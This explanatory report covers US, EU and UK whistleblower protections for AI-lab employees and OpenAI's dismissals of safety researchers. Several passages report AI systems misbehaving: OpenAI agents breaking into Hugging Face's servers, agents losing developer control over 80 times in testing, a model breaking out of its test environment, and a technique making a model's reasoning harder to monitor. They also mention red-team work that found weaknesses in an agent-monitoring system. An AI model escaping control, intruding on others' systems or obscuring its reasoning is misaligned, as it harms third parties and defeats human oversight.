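Suppose a researcher tests models for a large lab in San Francisco. She finds that a model the lab is about to release can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a biological weapon. Her managers leave the result out of the risk summary they publish with the model. If she tells someone, the lab might fire her, sue her for breaking her NDA, or sue her for disclosing a trade secret. A law that protects her from one of these may not protect her from the others.

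### Immunity from trade secret claims

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets labs sue over stolen secrets, also contains an immunity for whistleblowers (18 USC 1833(b)). Nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from someone who never received the notice.

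The immunity does not stop a lab from firing anyone or excuse breaking into files. It applies to trade secret law, so a lab might still claim that the disclosure broke a contract. Someone who qualifies may also face an expensive lawsuit before a court applies the immunity. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case at the start because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether he qualified.

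For AI, the most important requirement is that the disclosure concern a "suspected violation of law". A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but believes her lab has broken no law can't rely on this immunity when she explains the danger to an official.

### Reports that a lab has misled investors

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding a person from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. The SEC does not have to show that the threat silenced anyone. The rule applies to private companies too, which is why OpenAI's whistleblowers could invoke it in 2024. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. But only the SEC enforces the rule, so an employee whose lab breaks it depends on the agency to act.

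The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets people sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting to the SEC. They can get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. The SEC also pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that someone who has complained only inside the company can't use the Act's protection against retaliation.

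The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects internal complaints, but only at companies with publicly registered shares, their subsidiaries and their contractors. Employees may report suspected shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal agency, or a member or committee of Congress. If they face retaliation, they have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can win reinstatement, back pay with interest and their legal costs. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Act may protect staff at listed companies with AI products if they report such fraud or breaches.

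Anthropic's move to the stock market therefore affects its employees' legal protection. Sarbanes-Oxley protects a researcher at a listed lab who tells only her manager that the lab has misled investors about a failed test. Neither Act would protect her if the lab had no publicly registered shares. A listed lab must also publish regular reports to shareholders, which creates more occasions when hiding a test result could mislead them.

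But hiding a result that shows a danger to the public can defraud shareholders only if the result matters to investors. A lab that has already warned investors of catastrophic risks, as Anthropic does in its prospectus, can argue that it deceived nobody.

Protection can also depend on how the law defines an employee, as the history of Sarbanes-Oxley shows. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress closed that loophole in 2010, eight years after passing the Act. In 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

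### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any federal, state or local law. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and the state can fine the employer up to $10,000.

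*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the law and AI research institute LawAI, identifies two main limits of section 1102.5. The section doesn't cover contractors, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also protects a disclosure only if it concerns a violation of law, and a new kind of AI danger often isn't one.

The section also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. A lab could therefore argue that it dismissed our researcher for revealing a secret test method rather than for reporting a violation. The federal immunity should protect her from a trade secret suit over a confidential report to an official, but it doesn't guarantee her job. She would be safer if she described the result and left out the method.

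### What SB 53 added

California's SB 53, the state's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026 and strengthened employee protection in two ways.

The first was indirect. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and comply with a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. It also bars all developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Breaking these rules is now a violation of state law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. LawAI points out that employees can now correct a lab's public claims about its safety framework, but only by telling the authorities.

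This helps our researcher a good deal. Her lab has left a serious result out of a legally required summary, and she can reasonably believe that this is illegal.

The second change protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The lab may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. But this protection has two narrow conditions.

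First, the reporter must be a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Our researcher almost certainly qualifies, because testing for such risks is her job. An engineer who came across the same result while repairing a database probably does not. Many employees fall between these two cases and can't be sure they are covered until a court decides. LawAI notes that theft of model weights can count as a critical safety incident, so the definition might include everyone who works on information security. On a narrower reading, it might include only part of the safety team.

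Second, the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
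- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that helps a human criminal plan an enormous cyberattack doesn't meet the definition, because a human is directing it. Neither does a model that could harm hundreds of people in separate incidents. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of danger reaches the threshold. An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so the law can still protect her if she turns out to be wrong about the number of victims. But she still has to consider whether there could be more than 50, and AI tests seldom provide a figure.

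Employees can sue under SB 53 and recover their legal fees if they win. They can also ask the court for an early order, such as one that keeps them in their job during the case. The judge has to consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence, and the lab can't suspend the order by appealing. An early order may be worth more than a large payment years later, because a researcher who stays at the lab can still see what happens to the model.

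The cost of losing a lawsuit deters retaliation more than the official fine does. SB 53 left that fine at $10,000, which is 0.002% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. By contrast, a lab can be fined up to $1 million for breaking the law's transparency rules.

### What an employee has to prove

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report, so a case may depend on who has to prove the reason. Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5 and SB 53 use the same two steps. The employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision, even if it was not the main reason. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees suing under Sarbanes-Oxley don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

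Suppose our researcher tells the attorney general about the hidden result in March, and in May the lab dismisses her along with several colleagues. An email shows that her director mentioned the report while deciding whom to keep. That would probably be enough for the first step. The lab replies that it was cutting costs, and the jury thinks there is a 65% chance that she would have lost her job anyway. The lab would win under the usual civil standard, which requires only a probability above 50%. It would probably lose here, because "clear and convincing" means highly probable.

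Without the email, the timing might be her only evidence of retaliation. California's SB 497 presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt the same rule for AI whistleblowers.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group of people, including employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report to their company or directly to a public authority, but they need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted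 for another reason. National law must provide compensation and interim relief.

The Directive also allows people to disclose trade secrets if this is necessary to reveal the breach. It protects a person who goes to the press if the authorities have not acted in time, usually within three months, or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

The Directive still covers only breaches of law, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking its letter. This limit is less restrictive for AI because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a lab that ignored an alarming test result would often be breaking the law. Each member state applies the Directive through its own legislation, so it is a realistic protection for someone who works in Dublin or Paris, but much less so for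 someone in San Francisco.

Britain has protected reports of danger since the 1990s. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered, whether or not anyone has broken a law. They must reasonably believe this and that reporting it is in the public interest. Contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure are void. The Act also protects some disclosures to journalists, under strict conditions, when the problem is exceptionally serious. A Google DeepMind researcher in London has broader protection when reporting a danger than a researcher in California, but may have to wait much longer to join a rival.

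### Five people the researcher could tell

The table shows which American laws protect our researcher, depending on whom she tells. The middle column assumes that she reasonably believes the lab broke the law by hiding the result. The right-hand column assumes instead that the lab published the result accurately and is releasing the model anyway, which she considers reckless but not illegal.

| Whom she tells | If she believes the lab broke the law | If the danger breaks no law |
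|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Section 1102.5; SB 53; Sarbanes-Oxley if the lab is listed and misled investors | SB 53, if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic |
| The California attorney general | Section 1102.5; SB 53; federal immunity for trade secrets disclosed in confidence | SB 53, on the same conditions, but no trade secret immunity |
| A Senate office | Sarbanes-Oxley, for investor fraud at a listed lab; trade secret immunity; section 1102.5 and SB 53 are uncertain | Possibly SB 53, on the same conditions |
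| An outside evaluator | None, unless the evaluator is a government body | None, unless it is a federal body and SB 53's conditions are met |
| A journalist | None | None |

A researcher takes the least legal risk by reporting to her manager, since the information never leaves the company. The law protects her even if the manager hid the result she is reporting, but then her report may only warn him that she knows.

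If the researcher wants to report outside the lab, the attorney general is her best choice. If the lab has broken the law, she is protected against retaliation and has immunity for any trade secrets she has to disclose. If it hasn't (the right-hand column), she loses the immunity. SB 53 would still forbid the lab from punishing her or enforcing a contract that prohibits the report, and a trade secret lawsuit might count as retaliation. But no court has settled whether a state law can block a federal trade secret claim this way, so she should reveal as little technical detail as she can.

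A researcher who reports a national danger to a member of Congress could lose her job without having a clear legal claim. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" but does not define the term, and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. Section 1102.5 refers to government agencies, which raises a similar doubt. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to members of Congress, but only those about fraud and securities rules.

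An outside evaluator may understand the test result better than any official. If the lab's contract entitles the evaluator to see the result, our researcher can argue that she was doing her job. Otherwise she is disclosing confidential information to another organisation, and the whistleblower laws do not help. The evaluator's own staff also have little protection if they discover that a lab has reported their results selectively, because they are neither its employees nor its contractors. Gitau and colleagues point out that such testers often work under unpaid partnerships.

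No American whistleblower law clearly protects a private-sector employee who takes a safety concern to a journalist. Speaking to the press may also weaken the protection for an earlier report. If our researcher tells the attorney general in March and a newspaper in April, the lab can say it dismissed her for the interview, which is a lawful reason. She would then have to persuade a jury that the March report also contributed to her dismissal.

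### Danger that breaks no law

The right-hand column shows the main gap in American law. Governments usually regulate a technology after it has caused harm, but a lab employee may see the danger before then. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 advocacy groups wrote that earlier whistleblowers had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

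Sayidali and colleagues consider whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who, before the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, warned a government body that the model would break out of its test environment. They conclude that this is unclear. The warning, though correct and useful, would probably have fallen outside both Section 1102.5 and SB 53. Section 1102.5 would not have helped unless the employee could point to a violation. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but the employee would have had to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, which an intrusion into one company's systems would be unlikely to cause.

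New York's general whistleblower law protects employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. A danger to one person can be enough. They usually have to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, but not if, for example, the danger is imminent. Most of the leading American labs are based in California, however, where researchers don't have this protection.

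Protecting the person who reports such a danger doesn't ensure that anyone will act on the report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An official who receives a convincing warning may have to pass it to someone else or persuade the lab to act voluntarily.

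### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to close this gap. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S. 1792, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and not only at the largest labs. It would protect them when they report any of three things:

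- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with the power to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill would remove the doubt about the Senate office in our example. It would also protect an engineer who reported that insiders could easily steal the lab's model weights, even if the lab had never promised to stop them. It would not protect anyone who told a journalist or a private evaluator.

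An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. Employers could not use contracts to remove these rights or force employees into private arbitration.

The bill gives people up to six years to go to court, but they may have only 90 days to take the first step, a complaint to the Labor Secretary. Such complaints would follow the procedures of an existing law on airline whistleblowers, which sets the 90-day deadline. Unless Congress clarifies the point, an employee who relied on the six years might complain too late.

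Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill and come from two organisations that campaign for AI whistleblowers, object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the lab's response was inadequate, and that a lab could cite any response, however superficial, in its defence. The bill partly addresses this by protecting anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies, so an employee with good reason to think the response was inadequate should have a case even if a court later disagreed. But the phrase would still give the lab's lawyers another point to contest, and federal employees don't face this requirement.

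The remedy also suits ordinary wages better than pay at a lab. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% was equity. Whether "back pay" includes shares that had not yet vested is unsettled. If half of that pay is equity and a court doesn't count it, double back pay for a year would be about $557,000, which only replaces what the engineer lost. If the shares had since risen sharply, it would replace much less of the loss.

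The bill also does not mention visas. An employee whose right to stay in the country depends on the lab's sponsorship could lose that right long before winning a case. Gitau and colleagues propose treating withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and letting the employee stay and work while the complaint is pending. They also propose a fine of up to 1% of the company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $500 million in sales, the maximum would be $5 million, compared with California's $10,000.

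Congress has moved slowly. In mid-June 2026, 13 months after Grassley introduced the Senate bill, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it and its House companion as "introduced". That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

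### Employee protections in other AI bills

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments in March 2026 removed the whole section. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the ten section titles in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to employees. New York's general law still protects many of the same people, so removing the section weakened protection less than it would have in California.

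In Congress, a draft of the Great American AI Act included a part on whistleblowers, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called it the draft's best-thought-out provision, because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign away their rights under it. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July 2026, left it out but created a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. Employees could presumably have used the channel too, but the bill would not have stopped a lab from dismissing them for using it.

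The July bill would also have overridden parts of SB 53, according to the same commentary. This could have indirectly weakened protection for employees in California, because an employee can't report a violation of a rule that no longer applies.

By December Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that none of the three overrides stronger state laws. Their comparison covers testing, licensing and liability but not employee protections, so it does not show whether the bills contain any.

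A bill could help whistleblowers without mentioning them, by making more dangers illegal. The SAFE AI Act would let the government set binding safety standards, and a Californian who reported a breach of them could then claim protection under section 1102.5. The Act would also place government evaluators inside the labs. An employee could explain a test result to a federal official who understood it, which would remove much of the difficulty with private evaluators. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

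Whistleblower protection does not seem to be the first priority even for groups that favour it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations sent Senate leaders their minimum demands for a federal AI law, including binding standards and independent audits. The groups mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Several signatories, including Encode AI and Public Knowledge, had backed Grassley's bill the year before.

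### The case against wider protection

Wider protection would encourage more reports, and some of them would be wrong. A false report of accounting fraud may lose a company money and embarrass it until the facts come out, but a false report about an AI model could reveal a real training method or a real way around the model's safeguards. Correcting the report would not make that information secret again. Even an honest reporter may misread a faulty test, or attach a whole document when one paragraph would have been enough.

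Grassley's bill would protect reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices differ greatly in how well they keep secrets. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and directs the attorney general to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report on. The federal bill has no comparable instructions. This looks like a weakness, though Congress could fix it with a few sentences about how offices must store and share what they receive.

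A standard based on danger may also be too vague for this industry. Some lab employees believe their company's products could kill everyone. If "danger" were enough, they could claim protection for arguing against the company's entire business. The word "specific" is supposed to prevent this. Courts have decades of experience with the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases about federal employees, where they consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. A report that a particular model has learned to disable its monitor would probably meet that standard, while a general fear of superintelligence probably would not. But AI researchers disagree sharply about likelihood and timing, so many cases would be hard.

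An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could send a safety complaint first and then claim retaliation. The proposed 90-day presumption would make this more tempting, because the lab would have to disprove a motive it never had. A lab with good records could do so, but a manager may still keep an incompetent employee to avoid a lawsuit, which would be dangerous on a team that runs safety tests.

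There is a similar case for California's narrow definition. LawAI acknowledges that the people responsible for handling serious incidents are often best placed to assess them, so limiting protection to this group should produce better-informed reports. But the people who notice a danger won't always belong to this group, especially in a compartmentalised lab.

These objections are much less persuasive against a confidential report to an attorney general than against publication, because an honest mistake in a confidential report mostly wastes an investigator's time. A reasonable-belief standard also doesn't protect someone who invents a danger. The EU also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports, and Congress could do the same.

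Public disclosure is the hardest case. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if an earlier report had brought no adequate action, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Federal employees already have a right to disclose dangers to the public unless a law or national security order requires secrecy, so the paper's description of direct public disclosure as unprecedented in the United States is roughly true only of private employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the law protected her safety warnings, and she was reinstated the following year.

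A lab researcher might reveal something a thief could use, which Chambers did not. The proposal would exclude classified information, but most of a lab's secrets are not classified. Its exception for futile channels is also very broad, because an employee who distrusted the government could call almost any report futile. The exception for imminent danger is easier to defend, especially if it covered only the facts people need to protect themselves.

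## What happened to employees who raised or disclosed safety concerns?

American whistleblower law does not clearly protect an employee who takes a safety concern to a private organisation, and every lab has rules against sharing its secrets. OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers it accused of breaking such rules, in April 2024 and again around the end of September 2026. Both times, researchers said the company was really punishing them for their work on safety or for speaking up, and OpenAI denied it. Some people who resigned before criticising their labs have fared better.

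### Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for much stricter secrecy inside OpenAI before he publicly argued for it at AI labs. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo the year before, warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its weights and algorithmic secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. By his account, senior managers were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

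OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, citing a leak. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shown to three outside researchers for feedback after removing what he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI's staff commonly shared safety ideas this way. He also said the company told him he would have been warned rather than fired if not for his security memo. OpenAI said the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

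If Aschenbrenner's account of what OpenAI told him is accurate, the company fired him because of the memo, even if he had also broken a rule. OpenAI contradicts his account.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had come from Anthropic and studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Balesni, a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, worked on the same problem. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

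Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. OpenAI let two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The outside researchers published their report in late August, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

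OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). The Journal's story concerned confidential information they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. A week later, on 8 October, the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted a separate account on X.

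| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | His managers knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access, and she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

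Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said nobody told him which messages were at issue or gave him anything in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni took remarks in his exit call to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

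Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that such an effort could succeed only through extensive contact with outsiders. They said Balesni had coordinated it with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it.

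Wang's case involved an executive's inbox, not an evaluator. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her messages and the executive's appeared together, with nothing to show whose they were. She said that when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

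The three also denied a more damaging rumour, that they were the source for a 1 September article on the news site The Information. The article described a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that was supposed to make its reasoning harder to monitor. They wrote that they did not know who the source was, and that the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to limit such techniques. They had also heard talk of a board-level memo that someone had shared, but said OpenAI never raised it with them.

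They ended by asking OpenAI to keep its 12 September promise of lasting access for independent evaluators, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to let its safety researchers keep talking to outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are."

### OpenAI's reply

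OpenAI responded on X the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the conduct a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also said that its work depended on people being able to trust one another (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

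The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo, which it said it had circulated on 7 October, before the three went public. In the memo, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

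OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations is only weak evidence that it did not dismiss the three for holding unwelcome opinions, because a company can agree that outside evaluators are valuable and still resent an employee who speaks to them too freely. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC.

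The letter's other main claim was that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. The three are not neutral witnesses, and they gave no numbers, but at least some employees probably did become more cautious. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the safest response is to send less to outsiders. OpenAI would have this problem even if all three dismissals were justified, but could reduce it by telling staff exactly which rule applies.

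### What has happened since

METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked, and its list of publications up to 5 November doesn't mention them. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR. The October report is some evidence that it did not, though the two testers may have done most of the work before the dismissals.

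METR's silence is hard to interpret. It presumably has copies of what Korbak sent, so it could say whether anything in them surprised it. But it may have promised OpenAI confidentiality, and it relies on labs' goodwill to see their internal records.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, asking a court to order changes to how the company works. In the opening paragraphs of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety and quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. Those paragraphs do not mention the dismissals.

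The suit helps explain why the treatment of staff matters to a regulator. Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his inquiry by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with his office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If Bonta is right, he needs employees to tell him what the documents leave out. What happened to three of their colleagues may discourage them, even though the law protects a report to the attorney general much better than a conversation with METR.

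### People who resigned before they spoke

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused its leaders of hiding their fears from the public. Anthropic did not dismiss or sue him. David Robinson left OpenAI and spoke publicly, and he was not dismissed or sued either.

These cases are only limited evidence that labs tolerate critics, because a lab can't dismiss someone who has already left. They do show that labs don't automatically sue their critics. Coxon's disclosure also made a lawsuit unattractive, because it contained no technical secrets and a suit would have drawn more attention to it. Korbak and Balesni, by contrast, handled technical material about unreleased models.

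Resigning has drawbacks too. Coxon gave up his unvested shares, and people who leave can describe only what they saw up to their last day, while someone who stays can report whether the company ever introduced a promised safeguard. Leaving OpenAI has become safer since 2024, when the company stopped threatening to cancel departing employees' vested shares, a threat Daniel Kokotajlo had faced.

Employees who spoke publicly and kept working are better evidence that AI companies tolerate staff raising safety concerns. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, publicly agreed with Coxon. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among them.

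Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed, which is evidence against the simplest accusation, that the company dismisses anyone who wants it to slow down. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI punished frequent contact with outside evaluators, because few of the signatories would have had such contact. All three dismissed researchers had also posted on X in September about safety or slower development, which may have made managers notice them more than the average signatory.

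### Telling a security dismissal from retaliation

An employer can have a real complaint about how an employee handled information and also be glad to lose a critic. Assessing a dismissal therefore means asking whether the lab would have dismissed the employee for the same conduct if they had never raised a concern. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but six kinds of evidence can help them judge.

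Dismissal for a security breach should rest on a rule that existed before the conduct and that the employee could have understood. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The three reply that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along. Both accounts may be right, because a general policy could forbid staff to send research information outside the company even if nobody had settled how it applied to someone whose job was to explain that information to METR.

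If the policy required a named lawyer to approve every document before it went to METR, and Korbak sent some without asking, he would have broken a clear rule, even with good intentions. If it required only that staff share what METR needed and protect sensitive details, a manager who disagreed with his judgement would have reason to correct him, but much less reason to dismiss him.

OpenAI's 2024 exit papers treated even its "philosophies" as proprietary. If a company's working rules are anywhere near that broad, most researchers who talk to outsiders will eventually break them, and the company can find a violation whenever it wants one. This may have happened to Aschenbrenner. He said OpenAI objected mainly to a line in his document about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, although its leaders had discussed similar timelines in public.

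**Even enforcement.** A lab that applies its rules evenly will treat people who break them in the same way whether or not they are critics. Suppose that an auditor finds 40 employees who shared documents without permission, and that the lab dismissed four of them:

| Employees who broke the rule | Number | Dismissed | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had publicly raised safety concerns | 10 | 3 | 30% |
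| Had not | 30 | 1 | 3% |

The critics were about nine times as likely as the others to lose their jobs, so the lab would have to explain the difference. If it had dismissed nine of the 30 others, the rate would be 30% in both groups, and its claim that it was enforcing a security rule would be much more convincing.

The auditor would have to compare Korbak with other employees who dealt with outside testers, suppliers or business partners and sent them material of similar sensitivity. Safety researchers talk to outside evaluators more than other engineers do, so they have more chances to mishandle confidential material. They are also more likely to voice concerns about safety, so even a fair rule about sharing documents could catch many critics. OpenAI has published nothing that would allow this comparison, and its critics have not named anyone who did the same thing and kept their job.

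A dismissal soon after someone raises a concern is suspicious, and California law presumes retaliation in some cases when the gap is shorter than 90 days. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers around the end of September 2026, after they had spoken publicly that month. But safety was in the news all summer, and researchers like these were commenting on it constantly, so almost any dismissal date would have come soon after some criticism.

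It would help more to know when OpenAI learned of the conduct it objected to. METR and Redwood published their report in late August, so Korbak must have sent many of his messages before then. The timing would suggest retaliation if managers read those messages in August but objected only after he had posted on X, but not if they first found them during a security review in late September. The company had another reason to be nervous that week, since staff found the hidden audio recorder on 30 September, though nobody has publicly connected the recorder with the three researchers.

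The timing in Aschenbrenner's case is also ambiguous. He received his warning soon after he took his memo to the board, which suggests that the memo caused it. OpenAI dismissed him months later over a document he had written the previous year. Whether that delay is suspicious depends on when OpenAI learned he had shared the document, which is not publicly known.

The penalty should match the damage and the employee's intentions. Few people would object if a lab immediately dismissed someone who had copied its weights. If Wang's account is complete, her case was far less serious, and the obvious response would have been to fix the IT fault. OpenAI says each of the three broke its policies more than once, which suggests it would dispute that her account is complete. This should be easy to check, because the IT request and email logs would show when she asked for the access to be removed, which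 messages she opened, and how soon she reported it.

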